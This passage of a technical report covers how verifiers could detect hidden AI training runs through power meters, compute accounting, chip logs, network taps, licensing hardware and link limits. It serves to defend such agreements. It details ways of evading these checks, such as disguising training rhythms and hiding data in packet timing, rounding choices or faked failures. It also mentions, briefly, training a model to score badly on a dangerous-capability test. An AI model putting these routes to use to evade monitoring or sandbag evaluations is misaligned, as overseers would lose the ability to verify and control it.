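A data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 such probes. They could be cheaper than the one in the experiment, since accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Each probe would still need protection against tampering, and technicians would have to work around it during repairs.

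Companies may also object to what the probes could reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which attackers used physical emissions to work out a model's structure and weights. A sealed device could classify the recordings on site and release only the result, but the company would have to trust that the device kept nothing else.

### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on the data centre's power supply needs no access to the chips, and a few meters might cover the whole site. But such a meter measures all the jobs together and is far slower than the probe on the H200. Kimpson and colleagues therefore look for the regular pattern of synchronous training, which should still be visible in the site's total power use.

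A training run's rhythm drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. In simulations, a simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those whose rate typically varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

Their detector follows the drift using a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies in each. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

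score = (ΣL − λ × ΣJ) ÷ N

N is the number of frames. L measures how far the signal at the chosen frequency stands above the typical level in its frame. J is the number of frequency steps the path moves between consecutive frames, and λ is the penalty for each step. A training run that gradually slows down produces a strong signal along a smooth path. Inference sometimes produces strong signals too, but at unrelated frequencies, so the penalties for large jumps lower the score of a path that follows them.

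When the simulated operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary meter that records only the total for each half-hour would miss the rhythm in the power draw.

Even a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues pool the recordings. They compare each score with 5,000 simulated recordings without the large training run, and call the share that score at least as high p. They convert it into a measure of evidence:

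e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A recording with p = 1% gives e = 5, while p = 25% gives 1 and p = 50% gives about 0.7. The verifier multiplies these values as recordings come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five recordings in a row with p = 1% would trigger it. At an honest site, the values below 1 tend to cancel those above it, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 0.1% if the recordings are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that rate.

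### What hiding from the meter costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight broad ways of hiding from the detector. It still caught at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated it often, and they tested two forms of this:

| Form of work variation | Five-minute recordings hidden | Runs caught by the pooled test | Extra compute in small-scale training |
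|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 55% | All within six hours | 267% |
| Second form (best at hiding) | 73% | 87% within a day | 93% |

The variation requires extra compute because it makes each training step less efficient. The researchers measured this overhead on a model with only 30 million parameters, and adjusting the training settings reduced it from 93% to 81%. They don't know whether the overhead would be similar for a frontier model.

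Of the 200 simulated runs that used the second form, 26 went undetected for a full day. Watching for longer would have caught hardly any of them, because in 25 the evidence didn't grow on average. An operator who knew the test might be able to choose such a run in advance, so the 87% detection rate shouldn't reassure a verifier facing a well-informed state.

Needing nearly twice the compute would be a substantial burden for a cheater, but it is far less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. It would still give inspectors more time. In the earlier example, 1,000 diverted GPUs finished a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and inspectors who came every three months had about a one-in-three chance of arriving before the end. With 93% more compute, the run would take 56 days and the chance would rise to about 60%.

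A smaller hidden run might not need any disguise. In most of the simulations, the main training run had 90% of the site's AI power, and the lowest share the researchers tried was 20%. The detector still caught every run at 20%, but Gloria Z's example diverts only 1% of a data centre. The rhythm of 100 chips could easily be lost among the fluctuations of 9,900 others.

### Other loads, batteries and unsynchronised training

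The results for a whole data centre come entirely from simulated power readings. The simulated training follows published measurements of data centres and GPUs, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference and haven't compared it with real readings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms. The researchers plan to test it on real training with many GPUs but don't yet have the equipment.

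Some legitimate work also has a regular rhythm. A company might process a large batch of documents overnight, repeating the same calculation on one group after another. Some servers only process users' prompts and pass the results to other machines, which can also create a steady cycle. Even the circuits that manage an A100's power produced a rhythm, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. A verifier could list the known rhythms for each site and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could run its training at one of those frequencies.

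The rule may also permit some training, such as fine-tuning existing models or training small new ones. In that case, finding a rhythm doesn't show that the company has broken the rule. The verifier has to work out which job produced the rhythm and how much computing the job used.

Batteries and other power-smoothing equipment are a more serious problem. They can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute, so a meter on the grid side records a nearly constant load. Data centres have a good reason to install this equipment, because large swings in demand can disturb the electricity grid. A verifier therefore couldn't treat its presence as a sign of cheating. The verifier could put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the verifier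 will need access to the racks.

The detector also assumes that the chips work in step. In asynchronous training, groups of chips continue without waiting for each other, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't test whether this training leaves a detectable rhythm. Reinforcement learning that consists mostly of inference could also be hard to recognise. Network taps, which record traffic between chips, might help in both cases because they don't depend on a rhythm in the power supply.

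### How much computing a power reading can miss

Under a cap on training, the verifier also has to know how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so it might seem possible to work this out from the electricity bill. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the idea on an NVIDIA A100. They divide the energy that a chip uses into three parts:

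E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ is the number of hidden ones. The energy per operation is r₁ for declared work and r₂ for hidden work, and E₀ is the energy the chip uses for everything else. The meter measures only the total energy, E.

On the A100 chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being processed. To avoid accusing honest companies, a verifier has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work used the lower one, about half of the allowed energy would be left for hidden work.

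The researchers calculate that, if every condition favours the evader, a power reading can't rule out hidden computing of up to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in 16-bit operations, and hidden work might use a number format with fewer bits, which runs faster. In a test, they hid computing equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could have used.

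More information or stricter assumptions reduce the worst case:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the one above | Hidden computing it can't rule out (share of chip capacity) |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work uses, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work resembles the language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
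| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold, idle one | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of measuring it without trusting the operator is ready for use. Without that measurement, rerunning the work helps little, and the worst case stays at about 100%. An antenna next to the rack might pick up the clock signal, but they left this for future work.

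The calculation covers only one chip, not a whole data centre, where the operator could also choose how to divide the work between chips. If the best figure, 5.9%, applied to 10,000 chips, it would leave room for as much hidden computing as 590 chips could do at full speed, nearly six times the number in the example of 100 diverted GPUs.

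## Accounting for all of a data centre's computing

A power meter alone leaves a verifier unsure about hundreds of chips' worth of computing. The verifier can narrow that gap through compute accounting, which means making the operator explain what every chip was doing and then checking the explanations. Baker and colleagues prefer counting computing to counting electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which are small enough for an operator to hide easily.

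### The procedure

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and must show that it hasn't used them for a hidden training run. The accounting has six steps:

1. Inspectors count the chips and record each one's model and peak rate.
2. The company declares every job, including inference, failed experiments and non-AI work, with the chips and times it used.
3. It deposits a hash of each job's inputs and outputs with the verifier and keeps the originals.
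4. The verifier then picks jobs, or parts of jobs, at random.
5. The company loads the originals for those jobs onto machines that the verifier trusts. They check the originals against the hashes and rerun the work.
6. The verifier adds up the declared computing and compares it with what the chips could have done.

The verifier must pick its samples after the company has deposited the hashes, or the company could prepare honest records for only the jobs it knew would be sampled. Reruns can expose a false declaration but can't find undeclared jobs, so the verifier depends on the final comparison to find those.

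### How much can stay unexplained

N chips that each do r FLOP/s can do N × r × t operations in t seconds. To rule out a hidden run of T FLOP, the share of this capacity that the company can't explain must satisfy:

unexplained share < T ÷ (N × r × t)

In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a hidden 1% reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 116 days. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the old American reporting threshold, would take about 32 years. The table also shows the 5.9% that was the best result from power readings on a single chip:

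| Hidden run (FLOP) | Time needed with 1% unexplained | Time needed with 5.9% unexplained | Share that must be explained to rule it out over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 116 days | 20 days | More than 99.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 3.2 years | 196 days | More than 96.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 32 years | 5.4 years | More than 68% |

The verifier has to carry the unexplained amount forward from one audit to the next. For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula allows just under 1.3% of the computing to go unexplained over 90 days. A company that left 1% unexplained every quarter would pass each audit and still finish the forbidden run in its second quarter.

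Larger data centres need more precise accounting. In one with 200,000 chips, 1% of the computing reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days. Baker and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies buy more chips and as algorithms come to need less computing, so they think methods with significant error margins are best suited to the early years of an agreement. They also warn that a cheater could combine a small violation at a declared site with another at a hidden one. The verifier could allow for this by halving the threshold for each check.

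A company can also create spare capacity by exaggerating how long its honest jobs took. The training run in the earlier examples used 12.5 million chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. If engineers secretly raised the rate to 6 × 10¹⁴, the run would need only 8.3 million chip-hours, but the company could still declare 12.5 million and use the difference for another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rerun would produce the right weights, so it would expose the lie only if the verifier also worked out how fast the job should have run. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem. They suggest looking for declared jobs that seem needlessly slow, and for chips that use more power than those jobs need.

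### How many jobs to rerun

If a share f of the declarations is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When 1% are false, 299 samples give a 95% chance, provided that a rerun exposes every false declaration it tests.

The formula counts declarations rather than the amount of computing, which is what the rule limits. Suppose the company files 10,000 declarations and uses a single false one to hide 1% of its computing. A random sample of 299 declarations has only a 3% chance of including it. The verifier should instead pick chip-hours at random, so that a job with 100 times as much chip time is 100 times as likely to be picked.

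Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false records with 96% probability if 0.1% of records were false. They point out that this number doesn't depend on total traffic. But a larger site needs more checks to catch a hidden run of a given size, because the run takes up a smaller share of the site's computing. The 10²⁴ FLOP run that uses 1% of 10,000 chips would use only 0.05% of 200,000 chips over the same period, so the verifier would need about 6,000 checks instead of 299.

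### Shavit's chip logs and training transcripts

In 2023, Shavit proposed getting the records from the chips themselves. At random moments, a chip's firmware would briefly stop work and copy the model weights held in its memory. The operator would store the copy, and a hash of it would stay on the chip or go to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew them in advance could load harmless weights just beforehand.

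These weights act as a fingerprint of the training run, since nobody is likely to arrive at the same millions of numbers by chance. The operator must explain each snapshot with a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the program used it, and weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few random segments. It loads the weights saved at step i, trains for k more steps on the declared data, and checks that:

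‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

Wᵢ₊ₖ stands for the weights the operator saved at the end of the segment, and W′ᵢ₊ₖ stands for the weights from the rerun. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept.

A dishonest operator might invent a false history for a snapshot of a model's weights, for example by claiming that it showed the random starting point of a new model. Shavit would require operators to generate starting weights from a short number using a known program, so the verifier could generate them again. Operators could also deposit a hash of their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. This is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the original method for checking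 transcripts, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work.

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for logs and signs of tampering. If they visit once every T days and want to catch a run that lasts T days, the number of chips to examine is:

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q), where q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−gT))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the threshold in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, C is the number of chips, and g is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first part of q is the share of chips that the run needs, and the second is the chance that a chip has logged at least one snapshot.

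In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 30-day run needs at least 3.9% of the chips to reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have one, so examining 62 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. Strictly, this applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, since snapshots from the first 10²⁴ FLOP don't prove a violation because the company might have stopped there.

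Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could search ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. They would need a directory of every chip's owner. Shavit would start the directory at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. If chips disappeared on the way to a data centre, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them.

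The proposal had no reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore accepted that some chips would have to be exempt and that the guarantee would cover only the rest. When all of a data centre's computing has to be accounted for, every exempt chip adds to the unexplained share. If a site with 10,000 chips may leave 1% of its computing unexplained, 100 exempt chips would use up that whole margin.

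### Moving the checks outside the chip

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart based the accounting on a register of chip activities that each data centre would keep and let others check. In 2025, Baker and colleagues divided the test of whether declarations are complete into whether the known chips did any other large-scale work and whether anyone has a large hidden group of chips. Verifiers must also test whether the declarations are accurate and whether they comply with the rules, which makes four claims in total. A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so improving the other three checks adds little protection.

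They also relied less on chips reporting on themselves. Sensors outside the chips would estimate the total computing, and small "trusted clusters" would rerun samples of it. The verifier would supply and guard each cluster's machines, while the operator would control the cables leading out of the cluster and supervise its use. These proposals also account for non-AI work, which Shavit had to exempt, but the operator still has to prove what that work was.

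The verifier might not trust reruns on AI chips of the operator's brand, so Baker and colleagues suggest converting the operator's code to run on the verifier's own hardware. Another option is to simulate the operator's chips in full, but one of the experts they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would work only for tiny samples.

### Recording traffic without a shared trusted chip

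Two 2026 designs try to avoid needing a processor that both sides must trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete system. The other, by Cankaya and colleagues, specifies the device that would record the evidence. Both build on earlier proposals for special-purpose verification hardware, including one from Harack and colleagues.

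The evidence comes from network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. The operator cuts a group of AI servers off from the outside world except through links with taps on them. When a customer sends a question to a model on those servers, the evidence moves as follows:

1. The question passes a tap on its way in, and the answer passes one on its way out.
2. A device that the verifier trusts hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building.
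3. An optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator an identical copy of that outgoing signal. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the device is sending nothing else.
4. The operator stores the original traffic, along with a list of which jobs produced it.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre. The operator supplies the matching traffic.
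6. At least three separate computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the jobs. One belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party.
7. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree, and both sides can see exactly what leaves.

Each side needs to trust only its own computer and some optical parts that are simple enough to inspect. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on a shared processor. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. The fast chips that do the reruns don't need to be trusted either. The verifier's own small computer sends them the inputs but withholds the answer that the operator claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't simply return it.

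The operator might try to hide messages in the traffic, for instance in the timing of packets or in the port numbers that computers use to tell connections apart. A device called an active warden therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and replaces such numbers with random ones. Both sides contribute to the random numbers so that neither can choose them.

Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Some of the parts already work at full speed. Other researchers have built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable network switch, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to record its trading traffic. These examples suggest that the speed is achievable, but neither was a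 test of the system against a state that wants to cheat.

### What the taps leave uncovered

A tap on an outside link can't detect a training run inside the cluster. It is meant to stop the results from getting out, either as a finished model or as its answers. This could remove much of the reason to cheat, but a company that trained a model anyway would still have broken a pause on training.

Cankaya would fill the gap with timed memory checks and by comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done. The paper leaves the details of that comparison to others' research, which is not yet published. The taps make declarations much harder to fake, but the calculation for detecting undeclared work is less developed.

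Training is also harder to record than inference. Inference can be recorded in groups as small as a few hundred chips, because a model's internal traffic stays within the group. Chips that train together exchange far more data, so the operator must either put one boundary around the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal links. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost, but expects that internal taps would have to be introduced gradually.

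When training runs across several data centres, the data leaving one site might go to unmonitored chips. A reader of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong suggested monitoring every site and checking that each hash leaving one site matches a hash arriving at another.

The taps are useless if the operator can get data out another way, such as by radio, over the power lines, or on a drive carried out by a technician. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and every device they touch, as well as sensors for suspicious radio and sound. Blocking every bit is unrealistic, so the aim is to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second.

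### When honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. AI chips split up their sums in ways that depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. An honest rerun may therefore give a slightly different result, and the differences grow over many training steps.

Shavit's tolerance ε allows for this, but any tolerance also gives a cheater some room. With network taps, an operator could choose between answers that the verifier would accept and use those choices to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

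200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second

At that rate, the operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer.

Exact reruns would close this channel. Cankaya argues they are possible if the operator records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes during inference. Software written for this purpose has reproduced the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but Cankaya hasn't yet optimised it for speed.

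With exact reruns, the operator could still send messages by faking hardware failures, since the point at which an answer breaks off can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years.

A mismatch would then be much stronger evidence of cheating, but it could still come from a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, false accusations could wreck the agreement, while accepting every technical excuse would let cheaters pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on stages of investigation, but leaves them to negotiate what those stages should be.

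### Protecting secrets and paying for the checks

A hash doesn't always hide the data it was made from. If each hash covered a single token of an answer, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover ordinary text of up to about seven tokens from its hash within a month. They recommend including at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

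The sealed room poses a greater risk to the operator, because the verifier's own computer handles the operator's weights and customer data there. That computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others and blocking a result. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate if such disagreements exceed a set limit.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually make the room unnecessary. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and a company that set aside 100 of its 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000. If none failed that day, the company could show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But the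 proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce a chip's exact rounding. They would also take about ten times as much computing for a model 100 times larger, if the trend in the published measurements continued.

Storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, even under their deliberately wasteful assumptions. Training records also need space, because each saved copy of a large model's weights can take terabytes.

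Measuring the total computing may cost more than storing the records. Baker and colleagues think small error margins might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper, but it would leave more of the computing unexplained.

### Chips missing from the accounts

Even a perfect account of 10,000 declared chips would not reveal another 10,000 in a warehouse. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how undeclared chips could also be hidden inside a declared data centre, whether among declared servers, in areas that supposedly hold no chips, or in secret rooms. During a visit, staff could also move chips to areas that inspectors have already checked. Inspectors would therefore need access to the whole site, and satellite images could help them spot undeclared construction.

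Finding separate hidden sites is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the data centres it located hold only about three million chips, or 15% of the world total.

That leaves 4.5 million chips without a known owner in Epoch AI's data. Most may be in ordinary use, and a government could demand sales records that the public can't see. But if 1% of them were in secret clusters, and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, those 45,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 64 days. If a company left 1% of its 10,000 declared chips unexplained, those 100 chips would take decades to complete the same run.

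Large sites are difficult to conceal because they need a lot of power and cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining satellite images, power records and inspections. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, whose enormous electricity use could hide a secret data centre. Satellite images can also correct official accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't match visible activity at one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee.

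These methods work less well for smaller sites, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search becomes intractable as the size threshold falls. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, counting only buildings their owners label as data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart worry could contribute to a distributed training run, needs only 3.5 megawatts for its chips.

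For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips, from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and identity numbers that are hard to copy. Some chips might also report their own location. *An International Agreement* adds that governments could buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for a secret site.

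If authorities could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of an agreement, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Any chips missed in that search could remain in use until they wore out.

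## Limits built into chips and network links

Several proposals would build limits into the hardware, so that a forbidden job fails instead of just leaving evidence. For example, if a chip needs regular permission from outside to keep working, its owner can't use it for long without that permission, even in a warehouse that inspectors haven't found. The proposals differ in what they block and in who can lift the limit.

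| Mechanism | What it blocks | Who can lift the limit | Works on existing chips? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | All work beyond an authorised amount | Whoever signs the licences | Possibly, through new firmware | Designs on paper |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Jobs that break a programmed rule | The owner, a regulator or a group of states | Only in weaker, add-on forms | Early research |
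| Bandwidth limit | Training spread over several groups of chips | Whoever controls the cables and switches | Yes | Ordinary parts, disputed effect |
| Inference-only chip | Efficient training | Nobody, if the limit is in the circuits | No | A few products, some of which can also train |
| Location check | Nothing, unless a rule ties operation to location | Whoever writes that rule | Yes, on recent chips | Optional software |

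### Licences for a fixed amount of computing

Offline licensing makes a chip work like a prepaid electricity meter. The chip does an authorised amount of computing, measured in hours or operations, and then stops until its owner loads another licence. A typical design has five steps:

1. The chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator with the chip's identity.
2. The regulator signs a licence containing both, along with the amount of computing it authorises.
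3. The owner copies the licence to the server. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, which is why the scheme is called "offline".
4. The chip's firmware checks the signature and the random number, then adds the amount to a counter in protected memory.
5. The counter runs down as the chip works, and the firmware stops the chip when it reaches zero.

The random number stops the owner from loading the same licence twice, and the identity stops one licence from serving 10,000 chips.

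In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie argued that existing chips might support a basic version within about a year. The chips would need to accept only signed firmware, reject older firmware versions and have secure memory for the counter. Public documents suggested the H100 has these features. In *Part II* of the study that includes *Technical Options*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also think modified firmware could require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

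An update only limits chips whose owners install it, which an honest company would do but the owner of a secret warehouse would not. To limit hidden chips, the manufacturer has to build in the limit before the chips leave the factory, so millions of chips already sold would not have it.

The regulator also has to decide how much computing each licence should cover. If it licenses the company's 10,000 chips for 30 days at a time, they can do this much on one set of licences:

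10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough for a run as large as the European threshold before the regulator can refuse the next set. Weekly licences would reduce the amount to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a data centre would then stop if a technical fault at the regulator's office lasted more than a few days.

A licence of this kind limits the amount of computing but not its purpose. During a pause on training, the regulator would still have to license chips for inference, and the company could use the licensed hours to train instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each new licence depend on evidence that the previous period's work followed the rules. Offline licensing would then help enforce compute accounting, because a company that couldn't explain what its chips had done would lose the use of them. But the accounting would still have to detect any violation.

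An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) covers ways to slow AI work. A slower chip could keep essential services running after a mistaken refusal, but ten thousand chips at 1% of their normal speed can do as much work as the 100 diverted chips in the earlier example.

### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

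Nvidia has tried to restrict one kind of work on chips it sold. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards made for video games. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would recognise the calculation used to mine Ethereum and run it at about half the normal speed. Ethereum was then the most profitable coin to mine on such cards. Miners could buy a separate range of Nvidia products instead. A company spokesman said the limit didn't depend on the driver alone, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing it.

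Less than three weeks after the card went on sale in February, Nvidia removed the limit by accident. It published a test driver for software developers that contained internal development code, which switched the limiter off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it and continued to share it.

In May 2021, Nvidia started shipping cards with a revised limiter. By August, outside programmers had released mining software that recovered about 70% of full mining speed. In February 2022, hackers who had stolen internal files from Nvidia threatened to publish more of them unless it removed the limiter. Three months later, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

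The handshake was meant to block drivers that Nvidia hadn't approved, but Nvidia itself released the first driver that removed the limit, by mistake. A signature only shows who approved a program, so a signed program can still do something they didn't intend. An AI chip maker could make the same mistake, since its engineers also need software without the limits for testing. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring its own signature on every release as well as the maker's.

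Withdrawing the driver had little effect because older cards continued to accept it. Petrie and Aarne describe a firmware protection that addresses this problem, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and won't run firmware with a lower number. But the stored number has to increase on every chip, and an owner who prefers the faulty version has no reason to install the next one. A licence that expires is useful here because the regulator can refuse to renew it until the owner has updated the chip.

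Limiting Ethereum mining was also easier than limiting AI training would be. The mining calculation was public and fixed, and a miner who changed it would earn nothing, whereas a developer can rewrite a training program in many ways and still get a useful model. The hobbyists and mining firms trying to get around the limiter could share one solution over the internet. A company with a secret training run would probably keep its solution to itself, so the regulator might never learn that it needed to respond.

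### A second processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it connects to, with both inside a protective enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor with access to all data and instructions going to and from the chip. This processor could just report on the work, or it could check each job against a set of rules and block any that breaks them. For example, the rules might require a licence only for training runs above a certain size, so that ordinary work could continue without one.

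FlexHEGs could also address the tactic that defeated Slurm's limits, in which a company splits a model's training into two jobs, each below the cap. The guarantee processors could encrypt the model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could load them. If the processors also attached a signed total of the computing used so far, the second job's count would start at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of zero. For a run on thousands of chips, the devices could exchange signed messages to add up their totals. They could then prove that the model stayed under the cap without revealing the exact figure.

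Signed updates can change the rules, but the design doesn't specify who must approve those updates. The owner could set its own rules, for example to prove to customers that it keeps a promise, or a group of states could set them jointly. A rule could stop training when a model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous abilities. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and the problem of preventing this is still unsolved.

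Hardware needs stronger protection to prevent a violation than to report one afterwards. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure enough for verification, but a company or state willing to break the agreement openly could cut out the guarantee processor and keep using the bare chip. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the processor could be removed.

Petrie and Aarne compare four places to add the system:

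- Hardware built into the chip or its circuit board would be the most secure, but needs the chip maker's help and can't be added later.
- A separate component could be fitted to chips after manufacture, though an attacker could disconnect it more easily.
- New firmware would be quicker still, but relies on the protection the chip already has and is harder for outsiders to audit.
- Software would be among the fastest options but is the easiest to replace.

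An April 2025 study estimates that adding built-in hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the chip makers had started when the study appeared, the new hardware would have taken over between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade, so they favour parts that others could fit to existing designs.

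The network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster, is the most promising of these. A modified card could hold back data from any job that failed a check, without relying on the AI chip to report its work accurately. A device in a spare expansion slot could read the chip's memory instead, but a skilled attacker might falsify the readings before they reach the device.

The guarantee processor would also have to avoid mistakes. Suppose that each device has a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly blocking its chip. Over a 52-day run on 10,000 chips, the chance of at least one false stop is:

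1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10,000 × 52) ≈ 40%

Because the chips work in step, one chip stopping can hold up all of them until the run restarts from its saved weights. Petrie and Aarne suggest that adding 1–2% to the cost would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level backing.

It's also unclear whether a small processor can detect what an AI chip is doing. Options range from keeping a log for later audit to requiring the developer to declare the job's operations in advance. The flexHEG researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

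### Slow links between groups of chips

A simpler way to block a large training run is to slow the connections it needs. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on superintelligence would let an international agency restrict the speed and delay of links between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Inspectors could do this on existing machines by removing cables and sealing the remaining switches. An operator with administrator rights could undo a limit that existed only in the switches' settings.

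The idea relies on the fact that training moves much more data between groups of chips than inference does. After each step of synchronous training, the groups have to combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. There is one gradient per parameter, typically stored as a 16-bit number, so each group has to send at least 16 × P bits per step, where P is the number of parameters. If the link carries B bits per second, one exchange takes:

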